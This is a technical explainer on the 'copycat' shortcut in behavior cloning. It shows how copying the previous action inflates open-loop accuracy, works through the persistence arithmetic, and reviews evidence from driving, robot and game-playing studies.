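# Copying the previous action in sequential prediction: how the shortcut works and why average accuracy hides it

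## Predicting the next action, and two ways to test the prediction

Sequential prediction means predicting the next element of a sequence from the elements before it, and often from a current observation too. The element may be a word, a song or a driver's next movement of the pedals. When the sequence records the actions of a person or a controller, a model that predicts the next action can also perform it, and engineers train many robots and driving systems this way. In these sequences, an action is often the same as the one before it, so a model can get most of its predictions right by copying the previous action.

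*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why that can go wrong with a car waiting at a red light. There are two actions, brake (0) and throttle (1). The expert driver brakes in every frame while the light is red and presses the throttle in every frame after it turns green, so the recording reads 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. A rule that ignores the camera and repeats the driver's previous action makes only one mistake in the whole recording, when it predicts 0 in the frame where the driver first presses the throttle. In the next frame, the previous recorded action is already 1, so the rule predicts 1 and stays right to the end.

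When the same rule controls the car, it has no driver to copy. It repeats its own last action, which was to brake, so it keeps braking after the light turns green and the car never moves. On the recording, the rule was wrong for only one frame because it then copied the driver's new action.

### Learning from recorded actions

A common training method can produce this rule unintentionally. Imitation learning transfers a skill from an expert to a learner through demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) recommends it for tasks that a person can show more easily than program. Its most direct form is behavior cloning, in which an engineer collects demonstrations and uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a model that outputs the action the expert took in each recorded situation. The fitted model is a policy, a rule that turns inputs into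 actions.

Wen and colleagues state the training objective as a log-likelihood:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid \tilde{o}_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the expert's action at recorded step $i$, and $\tilde{o}_i$ is the observation history, which consists of the current observation and a fixed number of earlier ones. $\pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid \tilde{o}_i)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that action. If the policy assigns the brake a probability of 0.99 in a frame where the driver braked, the frame adds log 0.99, about −0.01, to the sum. If it assigns the throttle only 0.01 in a frame where the driver set off, that frame adds about −4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the total over all $N$ steps as large as possible. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same objective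 with a minus sign, as a loss to minimize, and adds the robot's task to the inputs. For actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

The sum gives every step the same weight, so the frame in which the driver sets off counts no more than any frame spent waiting. The sum also leaves out what happens once the policy acts, such as whether the car gets across the junction.

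The formula includes the history because a single observation is seldom enough. One frame from a forward-facing camera shows where the car ahead is but not how fast it is going, and it doesn't show a car alongside. Such a setting is partially observable, meaning that the current observation leaves out some of what the right action depends on. Earlier frames can supply some of this information. For example, two frames taken a moment apart can be used to estimate the speed of the car ahead.

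*Chronos* (2026), a paper on long robot manipulation tasks, argues formally for giving a policy access to history. Two histories can end in the same camera view and joint readings, yet the expert may act differently after each. For example, when an arm has to press a button twice, it looks the same hovering over the button after one press as after two. A policy that receives only the present observation cannot choose the right action in both cases.

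The same history also shows what the driver was doing. Two successive frames of an unchanging scene suggest that the brake was on. A policy can thus infer the previous action from the frames, even if it isn't supplied as an input, and then repeat it. Wen and colleagues named this failure the "copycat problem" in 2020.

### The expert's past and the model's own past

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, as a special case of behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text.

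In training, the model receives the true text up to some point and predicts the next token. Its input at the next step is again the true text, even if its prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing, a method that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace to Williams and Zipser (1989). When the model later writes text by itself, its input is the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that debates about language models often conflate these two modes.

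An open-loop test uses teacher forcing during evaluation. The evaluator takes recordings from outside the training set, feeds the model the expert's true past at every step, and compares each prediction with what the expert did. The model's predictions therefore don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model acts in a simulator or on a real machine, and its next input depends on its own action. The evaluator then counts outcomes such as routes completed, collisions, or objects picked up.

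Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply notation that makes the difference exact. Let $\ell(s, \pi)$ measure how far policy $\pi$ departs from the expert in situation $s$. Two averages of this quantity are available:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

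The left-hand average is over the situations the expert $\pi^*$ encounters, and behavior cloning minimizes it. The right-hand average is over the situations the policy itself encounters, and the policy's performance in use depends on it. Such a gap between training inputs and inputs in use is called covariate shift. For the copying rule at the traffic light, the left-hand average is close to zero. The right-hand average is large because the rule keeps the car stopped at a green light, a situation the expert left at once, and the rule is wrong in every frame there.

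*Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains the same gap in terms of inference. A probabilistic model of an expert's actions and observations may predict the expert very well, but we can't simply substitute the model's own actions for the expert's and keep drawing inferences in the same way. A driver's foot on the throttle is evidence that the light is green, whereas the model's own throttle command is not evidence of anything outside the model.

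### How far an open-loop score can stand in for a run

Evaluators have good reasons to prefer open-loop tests, which use recordings. These tests need few resources and no simulator, as *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) points out, and they give nearly the same result each time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that a closed-loop evaluation on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, takes hours per model and gives results that vary from run to run. However, open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

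*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares the two kinds of test on a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 of the resulting models on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 runs on the arm. Within each type, models with lower held-out error succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success at least as well. Across types, lower error went with less success. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest pose.

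Recorded demonstrations cannot contain that failure to move, because the demonstrator always moved. But they did contain idle time before the first movement. When Cowling cut this idle time from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

The comparison across types is not quite fair, because Cowling scored some policies over 24 predicted steps and others over as many as 100, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, yet one succeeded in 38% of its runs and the other in 73%. Nearly all of that difference came from whether the arm began to move, since their success rates were 71% and 73% among runs in which it did.

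*WorldToken* (2026) reports that, across 50 robot policies, lower error on held-out expert actions generally went with higher success in closed loop. But lengthening the history from five steps to ten lowered both error and success rate in each of two training runs. One would expect this if the longer history made copying easier, though the result does not establish that copying was the cause.

In driving, how well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop performance depends on the score used. Wang and colleagues compared seven published models and found no significant rank correlation between displacement error, the distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and the closed-loop driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43). This is weak evidence that there is no correlation, because a sample of seven models could only have revealed a very strong one. The result for UniAD, a well-known driving model,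 is more telling, since it had the lowest error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. A composite open-loop score, which includes checks of the predicted path for collisions and progress along the route, had a much stronger correlation with the driving score (0.90 across eight models). Its best single component was progress, which is zero for a car that stays still.

Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark for such driving models, and found that its default controller could replace a model's steering with an angle toward the next point on the route. When they switched this off, UniAD's driving score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.42 to 19.76, so much of the earlier score had come from the controller. The benchmark's comfort rating also tracked the time a car spent stationary almost exactly,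 with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models, so a car stuck at a green light would have rated as very comfortable.

### Shortcuts and overfitting

Copying the previous action instead of reacting is an example of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout well, but it did no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

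Relying on a shortcut differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new examples from the same source, so the usual test on randomly held-out data detects the problem. The same test misses a shortcut because the regularity behind the shortcut holds in the held-out data too.

Copying passes the held-out test because in a new recording from the same source, the driver again waits at the red light with a foot on the brake, and the copying rule again errs in one frame. In 2020, Wen and colleagues used held-out results to rule out overfitting as the explanation for earlier failures. Policies given a longer history had assigned higher likelihood to held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when run, whereas overfitting would have lowered the held-out likelihood. Collecting more recordings of the same kind may not solve the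 problem. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that teacher forcing lets language models learn a related shortcut. Their task uses a graph in which several arms lead out from a center, and the model has to write down the path from the center to a given goal. Teacher forcing gives the model the true path so far as input, so it can find almost every further node by looking up the one edge that leads on from the last node. Only the first step out of the center requires knowing which arm ends at the goal. The Transformer and Mamba models they trained both failed at the task, even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training. A held-out test would expose this failure, but only at one position in each answer, because the model gets many other positions right by lookup. Training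 the model to predict several tokens ahead, without the true path as input, fixed the problem in some settings.

A model can be correct to predict that the last action will be repeated. On an empty highway, for example, the right action is usually the one the driver was taking a moment ago. Copying becomes a shortcut when the task calls for a response to the observation and the policy relies on the previous action instead. Suppose two policies are braking at a red light, one because the light is red and the other because it braked a moment before. Their outputs are identical until the light changes.

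## Persistence, and the arithmetic of an average score

A recording distinguishes those two policies only where the driver's action changes, so it matters how often that happens. Persistence is the tendency of consecutive actions in a dataset to be the same, or nearly so. The switching rate, *p*, measures this as the share of steps at which the recorded action differs from the previous one. Steps where the action differs are change steps, and the rest are repeat steps. If a driver waits at a red light for 60 frames and then drives for 40, only one of the 99 steps after the first is a change step, so *p* is about 0.01.

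The copy baseline always predicts the previous recorded action. It is right at every repeat step and wrong at every change step, so its accuracy is 1 − *p*. Anyone who has the recordings can compute this accuracy without training a model. When the actions are numbers, such as steering angles, two readings are seldom exactly equal, so the evaluator must decide how close they have to be to count as the same. The value of *p* depends on that decision.

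### Accuracy on repeat steps and on change steps

Let *R* be a model's accuracy on repeat steps and *C* its accuracy on change steps. A recording of *N* steps has (1 − *p*)*N* repeat steps, of which the model gets a share *R* right, and *pN* change steps, of which it gets a share *C* right. Adding the correct predictions and dividing by *N* gives the overall accuracy:

$$A = (1-p)R + pC$$

Suppose *p* is 0.05, so 1,000 steps contain 950 repeats and 50 changes. The copy baseline, which ignores the scene, has *R* = 1 and *C* = 0. It predicts all 950 repeats correctly and misses all 50 changes, for a score of 95%. A responsive model with *R* = 0.96 and *C* = 0.70 predicts 912 repeats and 35 changes correctly, or 947 steps in all. It scores 94.7%, slightly lower than the baseline.

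To beat the copy baseline, a model needs *A* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

$$C > \frac{1-p}{p}\,(1-R)$$

At *p* = 0.05 the fraction equals 19, so a model needs 19 percentage points on change steps to offset each point it loses on repeat steps. With *R* = 0.96, it needs *C* above 0.76 to beat the copy baseline. If *R* is below about 0.947, the model scores less than the baseline even if it predicts every change correctly.

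A score above the copy baseline guarantees that the model predicted some of the changes. Since *R* cannot exceed 1, *C* must be at least (*A* − (1 − *p*))/*p*, so a model that scores 97% in this example has predicted at least 40% of the changes. A model that scores 95% or less may have predicted none.

Some errors on repeat steps may only be differences in timing. A model that predicts the throttle one frame before the driver presses it makes one mistake, the same number as the copy baseline. If it predicts the throttle two frames early, it makes two mistakes and scores lower than the copy baseline, even though a stationary car controlled by that baseline would never start moving.

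### The same limit in bits

Behavior cloning usually maximizes likelihood and not accuracy, so it is worth repeating the calculation in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Take two actions that are equally common overall, again with *p* = 0.05. Someone who knows nothing about the past faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the next action. For someone who knows the last action, the remaining uncertainty is:

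$$H = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing the last action therefore removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty about the current one, so the current observation can add at most 0.29 bits per step on average.

Likelihood penalizes copying more than accuracy does. A model that always assigns repetition a probability of 0.95 loses 0.07 bits at each repeat step and 4.3 bits at each change step. Change steps are a twentieth of the data but account for about three quarters of this model's loss. Learning to predict changes would therefore still reduce the training loss, but only a few examples contribute to that reduction.

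The switching rate also depends on how often the recorder takes a reading. If a driver changes pedals every two seconds on average, *p* is 0.05 at 10 readings per second and 0.025 at 20. For the same driving, recording at 20 readings per second raises the copy baseline's score to 97.5% and lowers the most that the observation can add to 0.17 bits per step.

Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, showed how the sampling rate affects training. They gave a small transformer four points and had it predict the smooth curve through them as a sequence of values, each rounded to one of 256 levels, and varied the number of values per curve from 25 to 800. The error was low at low sampling rates and rose steeply as the rate increased, until the model only repeated the first value of the curve. The curves were no harder at high rates, but the closer together the values are, the less new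 information each one carries, so a model can reach a low training loss by copying the latest value. When Pertsch and colleagues compressed the curves before training, so that each token carried more information, the error stayed low at every rate.

### How a recording hides a slow response

Teacher forcing, which feeds the model the expert's true past, also hides delay. Suppose a model repeats the previous action unless it notices a cue to change, and it notices the cue with probability 0.1 at each step. In an open-loop test, it misses nine changes in ten. But each missed change causes only one error, as with the copying rule at the traffic light, because the model then copies the expert's new action from the log. With *R* = 1 and *C* = 0.1, its accuracy at *p* = 0.05 is 95.5%, higher than that of both the copy baseline and the responsive model.

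When this model acts alone, the probability that it first responds at step *k* is 0.9<sup>*k*−1</sup> × 0.1, so on average it first responds at step 1/0.1 = 10. At 10 steps per second, that is about a second late. In 12% of cases it still has not responded after two seconds.

We can also work out how often each model would be right when acting alone, if we simplify the task. Assume that there are two actions, that the right one switches at random in one step out of 20 whatever the model does, and that the model is right with probability *R* if its own last action is still the right one and with probability *C* if it isn't. Let *m* be the long-run share of steps at which the model is wrong. Just before it acts, its last action is the wrong one for the new step with probability *x*:

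$$x = m(1-p) + (1-m)p, \qquad m = x(1-C) + (1-x)(1-R)$$

Solving the two equations for *m* gives the fifth column of this table.

| Model | *R* | *C* | Right on the recording | Right when acting alone | Average step of first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 1 | 0 | 95.0% | 50% | never |
| Slow model | 1 | 0.10 | 95.5% | 76% | 10 |
| Responsive model | 0.96 | 0.70 | 94.7% | 93% | 1.4 |

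The responsive model goes from last place to first. These percentages count all mistakes equally, however, so ranking first doesn't make it the best choice for every task. At 10 steps per second, it makes an uncalled-for change about every three seconds. It usually corrects the change at the next step, but a tenth of a second of throttle at a red light may be worse than starting a second late. The calculation also assumes that the models' mistakes don't lead them into unfamiliar situations, which favors all three.

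### Persistence in real recordings

*Modeling Interdependent and Periodic Real-World Action Sequences* (Kurashima, Althoff and Leskovec, 2018) lists the copy baseline by name, as the Copy Model, which makes it easier to find than in most papers on next-action prediction. The study used 12 million entries that 20,000 people had made in apps for logging activities such as meals, runs and sleep. Each method predicted a user's next entry from the time of that entry and the user's history. Eleven baselines, including the Copy Model, scored between 36% and 57% on data from the Argus app and between 20% and 46% on data from Under Armour's apps. The best baseline on both datasets was a recurrent neural network. The researchers' own model, which combined the time of day, recent activities and daily rhythms, scored 60.9% on the Argus data and 50.9% on the Under Armour data.

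Since the Copy Model scored no higher than the recurrent network, at least 43% of the Argus entries and 54% of the Under Armour entries must have differed from the entry before. These sequences are far less persistent than a driver's pedal positions because each entry represents a whole activity. A two-hour bike ride is one entry here, but it would be 72,000 entries if it were recorded 10 times per second.

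The choice of users affected the figures too. Kurashima and colleagues kept only people who logged at least two different activities a day on average in Argus, or four in the Under Armour apps. Some of the excluded users might use an app only to track their sleep, which would make their next entry almost trivial to predict, so including them would presumably have raised the Copy Model's score. The study also tested copying on the timing of entries, by predicting that the next interval would be as long as the last one. This rule did clearly worse than the other timing baselines on both datasets, so a sequence may repeat its actions without repeating the intervals between them.

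Game recordings are closer to the driving example. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play many games at 20 steps per second, and observed that players often hold a key for several frames. At 20 steps per second, a player would have to press or release a key twice a second for *p* to reach even 0.1. Their model did well on offline metrics but played poorly until they hid its past actions from it. In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) trained a model for the shooter game Quake on about 475 hours from the *Pixels to Play* project's public recordings, using every second frame, and found that adding the keys' previous state as an input made the next state easy to predict by a shortcut.

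Neither Yue and colleagues nor Malyshau report a switching rate or a copy-baseline score, so it is hard to judge how much their offline results depend on held keys. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) deliberately builds persistence into the random actions its Minecraft agents try. The noise that generates these actions changes slowly from step to step, because real players often keep doing the same thing, such as moving forward, for several steps.

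An average score can also be high because one action is much more common than the others, which is a different problem from persistence. In the two-action example, always predicting the same action scores 50% and copying the previous one scores 95%. If the actions were independent draws, with one of them taken 90% of the time, always predicting that one would score 90% and copying would score 82%. Much real data has both properties, including the nuScenes dataset, which has long stretches of straight driving.

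*Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of imbalance from the racing game Trackmania, where players press the accelerate key four times as often as either steering key. A predictor that always predicts "accelerate" therefore does well on aggregate accuracy. One of the paper's models was 88.7% accurate, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed presses and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.91 for accelerating and only 0.26 for the rarely used reset key. This model could not have copied earlier key presses, because it inferred the keys from video and never received them as input. A copy baseline would not have revealed its weakness, so an evaluator also needs a baseline that always predicts the most common action.

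Recent benchmarks for predicting what computer users and other people do next use different simple rules as baselines. *SERUM* (2026), a paper on user modeling, reports next-action accuracy for individual videos in a table. The table includes a majority rule, two kinds of random guessing and a Markov model, which predicts whatever most often followed the last action, but it has no column for copying. The Markov model partly fills this gap because it makes the same prediction as copying whenever an action is most often followed by itself.

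In one video of someone working on coding problems, the majority rule scored 94.3% and the Markov model 92.6%. Copying would have scored at least about 88%, because only 5.7% of the steps had a less common label, and each such step can cause at most two changes, one when the label appears and one when it ends. In a second coding video the majority rule scored 100%, so the label never changed during the test and we cannot use the video to test whether a model responds to anything. A video about pizza had 45 different labels, and the majority rule scored 0% on it and the Markov model 5.9%. An average over all the videos would hide these differences.

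Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, collected more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. A language model judged how closely each predicted series of actions resembled what the user did next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new system beat a finetuned model by 79% and the best prompted one by 39%, and 17.1% of its predictions scored 0.5 or more. These headline comparisons don't show how well a predictor would score by repeating the user's last few actions. That score could be quite different from the score for repeating raw inputs, because the software that prepares the data first groups neighboring inputs of the same type, such as two quick clicks, and then describes the result as a higher-level action. This grouping removes many repeats before prediction begins.

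Whether two actions count as the same can also depend on how the data records them. A person who formats ten cells in a column performs ten different actions if each is recorded with its cell address, but repeats the same action if each is recorded by its distance from the previous cell. Some of the predictors in *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) use such relative positions. The benchmark's main metric is the percentage of the user's actions that accepted predictions save. A prediction that repeats the last operation one cell further down therefore earns credit when it spares the user some work, which is a reasonable way to treat repetition the user wants.

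### Good policies that repeat themselves

A high rate of repetition is not in itself a sign of error. In *TAAC*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of demonstrations. At every step, the agent generates a candidate action, and a second component chooses between it and the previous action based on the current situation. The agent can therefore repeat an action for as long as that works and stop at any step.

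Even after training, the agents repeated 89% of their actions when driving a car up a steep hill, 39% when walking on two legs over difficult terrain, and 49% when picking up an object with a robot arm. They performed very well on all three tasks, although in theory the best policy for a task with continuous actions would compute a fresh action every time. Across 14 tasks, the share of repeated actions ranged from 1% to 89%, and it was 55% in a driving simulator. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best method on each task, the agents averaged 0.96, against 0.78 for the best of six other methods. A copy baseline would score 89% on recordings of the hill-climbing car, even though the agent chose at each step whether to repeat its previous action.

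Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the repeats. The old action and the new one are often about equally good, as when the arm is lifting an object through the air or the walker is in the middle of a jump. A network of limited size may also perform better if it repeats actions at easy moments and uses its capacity for the critical ones. The repeated actions were often well inside the permitted range, so the agents weren't just stuck at maximum force.

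Two of the rival methods show when repetition does harm. One repeated every action a fixed number of times without checking. It had the highest average score of the six, but did badly at walking and running. The other chose at each step whether to repeat, but without comparing the old action with the new candidate. On the pick-and-place task, where the successful agents repeated about half of their actions, this method still tended to repeat with very high probability late in training, and scored very poorly.

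## The copycat problem in trained policies

Yu and colleagues trained agents that compared the previous action with a new one before repeating it. Behavior cloning includes no such comparison. Long before anyone took measurements, engineers suspected that behavior cloning would teach networks to copy the previous action.

### Early reports from driving

In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005), LeCun, Muller and colleagues described a half-meter-long robot truck that steered around obstacles using two cameras. They trained its network on 95,000 pairs of images to predict a human driver's steering. The network received only the current pair. Several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect, but they would also have revealed the current rate of turn, which predicts the next steering angle very well because drivers steer smoothly. LeCun and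 colleagues left the earlier frames out because they expected a network trained on them to continue whatever turn it was in, so that the robot "would simply turn in circles".

They report no test of this prediction. Their network's output differed from the driver's choice of left, right or straight in 35.8% of test frames, yet its steering would have avoided nearly all the obstacles. A network that continued the current turn would probably have matched the driver more often and driven far worse.

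In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) gave a similar warning about a network they trained on about 60 days of real driving. One input was a trail of points showing where the car had been over the past eight seconds, and they wrote that the network could "cheat" by extending the trail. For example, the expert in the recordings slows down before a stop sign, so the network may learn to stop only if the trail shows the car slowing. When such a network drives, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the trail in half the training examples for every model they compared, so their results don't show how badly a network would drive without this precaution.

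In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each policy received a camera image and an overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's own past positions. Adding these positions lowered the loss on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policies drove in places they had not seen in training, collisions per 100 meters rose from 3.38 to 6.49, and the average distance between the game's rescues of a stuck car fell by 46%.

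Collision rates varied widely between runs, but when the overhead view always had north at the top, adding the past positions again lowered the loss and raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60. Adding a road map instead also shortened the distance between interventions, though by less, and slightly raised the held-out loss. Only the past positions lowered the loss while making the driving worse. Wang, Devin and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data, whereas de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, took the same numbers as evidence that the policy had mistaken something that accompanies the driver's action for its cause.

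### Stopped cars that stayed stopped

A policy can learn a similar habit without any history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) gave a driving policy one camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as taking the next right. They included the speed because the policy could not otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake. But in the training data, a stopped car almost always stays stopped in the next frame. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. At a standstill, the speed reveals much the same thing as the previous action, since the driver of a stopped car usually hasn't been pressing the throttle.

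They trained policies on 2 to 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator and counted the runs that timed out after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds without using the throttle. The share of such runs grew with the amount of training data. The effect is clearest in a town and weather that the policy had not seen, with no other traffic to wait for. A policy trained on 10 hours completed 91% of its runs there and ran out of time in 4%. One trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time in 42%.

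More data did not have this effect everywhere. In the same town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%, and in the training town they stayed at 1% to 2%. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the extra hours contained mostly common behavior, such as waiting, and too little new behavior. Two policies trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds also failed in different ways. One collided more, and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. A smaller network, trained on the same data, learned little beyond standing still at traffic lights.

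When Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, the share of runs completed in the empty, unfamiliar town rose from 66% to 90%, though some cars still stopped and never restarted.

### Two conditions for copying

Wen and colleagues attributed many of these failures to the copycat problem, which they expected under two conditions. First, the expert's consecutive actions are strongly correlated, which makes copying accurate. Second, the policy can easily recover the expert's past actions from the observation history, which makes copying possible. The activity logs in the previous section meet the second condition because a user's history lists the past entries, but they meet the first only weakly because consecutive entries often differ.

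Leaving the previous action out of the inputs often does not prevent copying, because the policy can infer that action from successive frames. Removing the earlier frames as well would stop the copying, but the policy would lose the information about motion that they provide.

Wen and colleagues tested how much a policy can recover in this way on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used behavior cloning to train a policy that received the robot's joint positions at two successive steps and no actions. They then trained a small network to predict the expert's previous action from the policy's internal features and the expert's current action. Its mean squared error was 0.38 × 10⁻³, against 5.00 × 10⁻³ for a network given only the current action. The policy's features therefore contained the previous action almost exactly.

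### Measuring copying on six simulated robots

The study used five standard control tasks besides Hopper. In four of them, a robot walks or runs (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d), and in Reacher, an arm reaches for a target. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning that had full information about the robot. The researchers hid velocities and external forces from the clones, so a clone needed joint positions from two steps to tell how fast a joint was moving.

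The history helped here, unlike in the driving studies. In five of the six tasks, clones with two steps of positions earned more reward than clones with one step, and on Humanoid they earned about the same. But the two-step clones earned less than the experts in every task, usually far less.

To test whether the clones were copying, Wen and colleagues recorded each policy while it controlled the robot, then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The network received no observations, so a low error means that the policy's next action follows largely from its earlier ones. In every task, the error was 3 to 38 times lower for the clone than for the expert. Some failures were also easy to see. One Walker2d clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

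One of the paper's reviewers suggested another reason for the low errors. If an expert's actions are noisy, a clone learns something like their average, which is smoother than the actions and therefore easier to predict, even if the clone doesn't copy. The reviewer proposed a comparison with a clone that has no history, and Wen and colleagues replied with results for clones that saw only the current step. These clones were also given velocities, so they had the same information about the robot's motion as the clones with a history. The table gives the prediction errors for all three kinds of policy. Errors can be compared only within a row, because each task has its own scale.

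| Task | Expert | Clone with velocities, no history | Clone with history | Share of expert's reward earned by clone with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.91 | 3.56 | 0.66 | 75% |
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 | 3.32 | 2.97 | 61% |
| Hopper | 8.60 | 2.55 | 1.07 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 6.93 | 6.32 | 0.18 | 11% |
| Reacher | 1.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 | (rewards are negative) |
| Walker2d | 2.47 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 24% |

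The reviewer was partly right. The clone without a history was as predictable as the one with a history on Reacher, and nearly as predictable on HalfCheetah, so averaging could explain most of the result in those two tasks. It explains almost nothing on Humanoid, where the error fell from 6.93 to only 6.32 without a history but to 0.18 with one. The other three tasks lie in between. The comparison may also understate copying because, as in the inertia problem, a speed reading can serve as a shortcut.

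Wen and colleagues also report that the more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned. The published numbers only weakly support this. Humanoid had the largest drop in error and the smallest share of reward, but Ant had the second-largest drop and the largest share. Six tasks of very different difficulty can't establish the relationship, and Wen and colleagues regard predictability as only one of the things that affect reward. Predictability is also an imperfect sign of copying, because a robot that has fallen and lies still is easy to predict whatever made it fall.

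### Removing the previous action from the features

A stronger test is to stop a policy from using the previous action and see whether it performs better. To do this, Wen and colleagues split the policy's network into an encoder *E*, which turns the observation history into features $e_t$, and a decoder *F*, which turns those features into an action. They added an adversary network *D* and trained it to predict the expert's previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail.

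In this simple form, the method removes too much information. Suppose a driver changes pedals at 5% of steps, and the features contain only the color of the traffic light. The adversary can infer the current action $a_t$ from the color and guess that $a_{t-1}$ was the same, which is right 95% of the time. To make the adversary fail, the encoder would have to remove the color from the features, but the decoder needs the color to choose $a_t$.

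Wen and colleagues therefore also gave the adversary the expert's current action, making it a "target-conditioned adversary". This adversary can reach 95% accuracy without the features. Knowing the color of the light doesn't improve its predictions, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove that information. If the features revealed the driver's previous action, however, the adversary's accuracy would rise to 100%, because they would identify the 5% of steps at which the driver changed pedals. The encoder can hinder the adversary only by removing this extra information. Formally, it maximizes $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$, the uncertainty about the previous action that remains given the features and the current action.

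The full method also has an information bottleneck, which limits how much information of any kind passes from the encoder to the decoder. The encoder outputs the mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and spread of a normal distribution, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training penalizes the distance between this distribution and a standard normal one, which contains no information about the observations. The complete objective is:

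$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_{e_t}, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error. The first term is ordinary behavior cloning, and the second is the bottleneck, with weight $\lambda = 0.001$. The third is the adversary's error in predicting the previous action, with weight $\alpha = 2$. Because this term is subtracted, minimizing the total trains the encoder to increase the adversary's error. The adversary is trained to maximize the total, which reduces that error. Training alternates between updating the encoder and decoder and updating the adversary. The adversary needs the expert's current action, which isn't available when the robot acts alone, but the trained policy uses only the encoder and decoder.

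### Higher error and better hopping

On Hopper, plain cloning with a history had an error of 0.89 × 10⁻³ in predicting the expert's actions on held-out data, and earned a reward of 293 when it controlled the robot. The policy trained with the target-conditioned adversary and no bottleneck had an error of 9.48 × 10⁻³ and earned a reward of 683. Its prediction error, which behavior cloning minimizes, was more than ten times higher, yet it earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between the two by held-out error would therefore have selected the policy that earned less reward.

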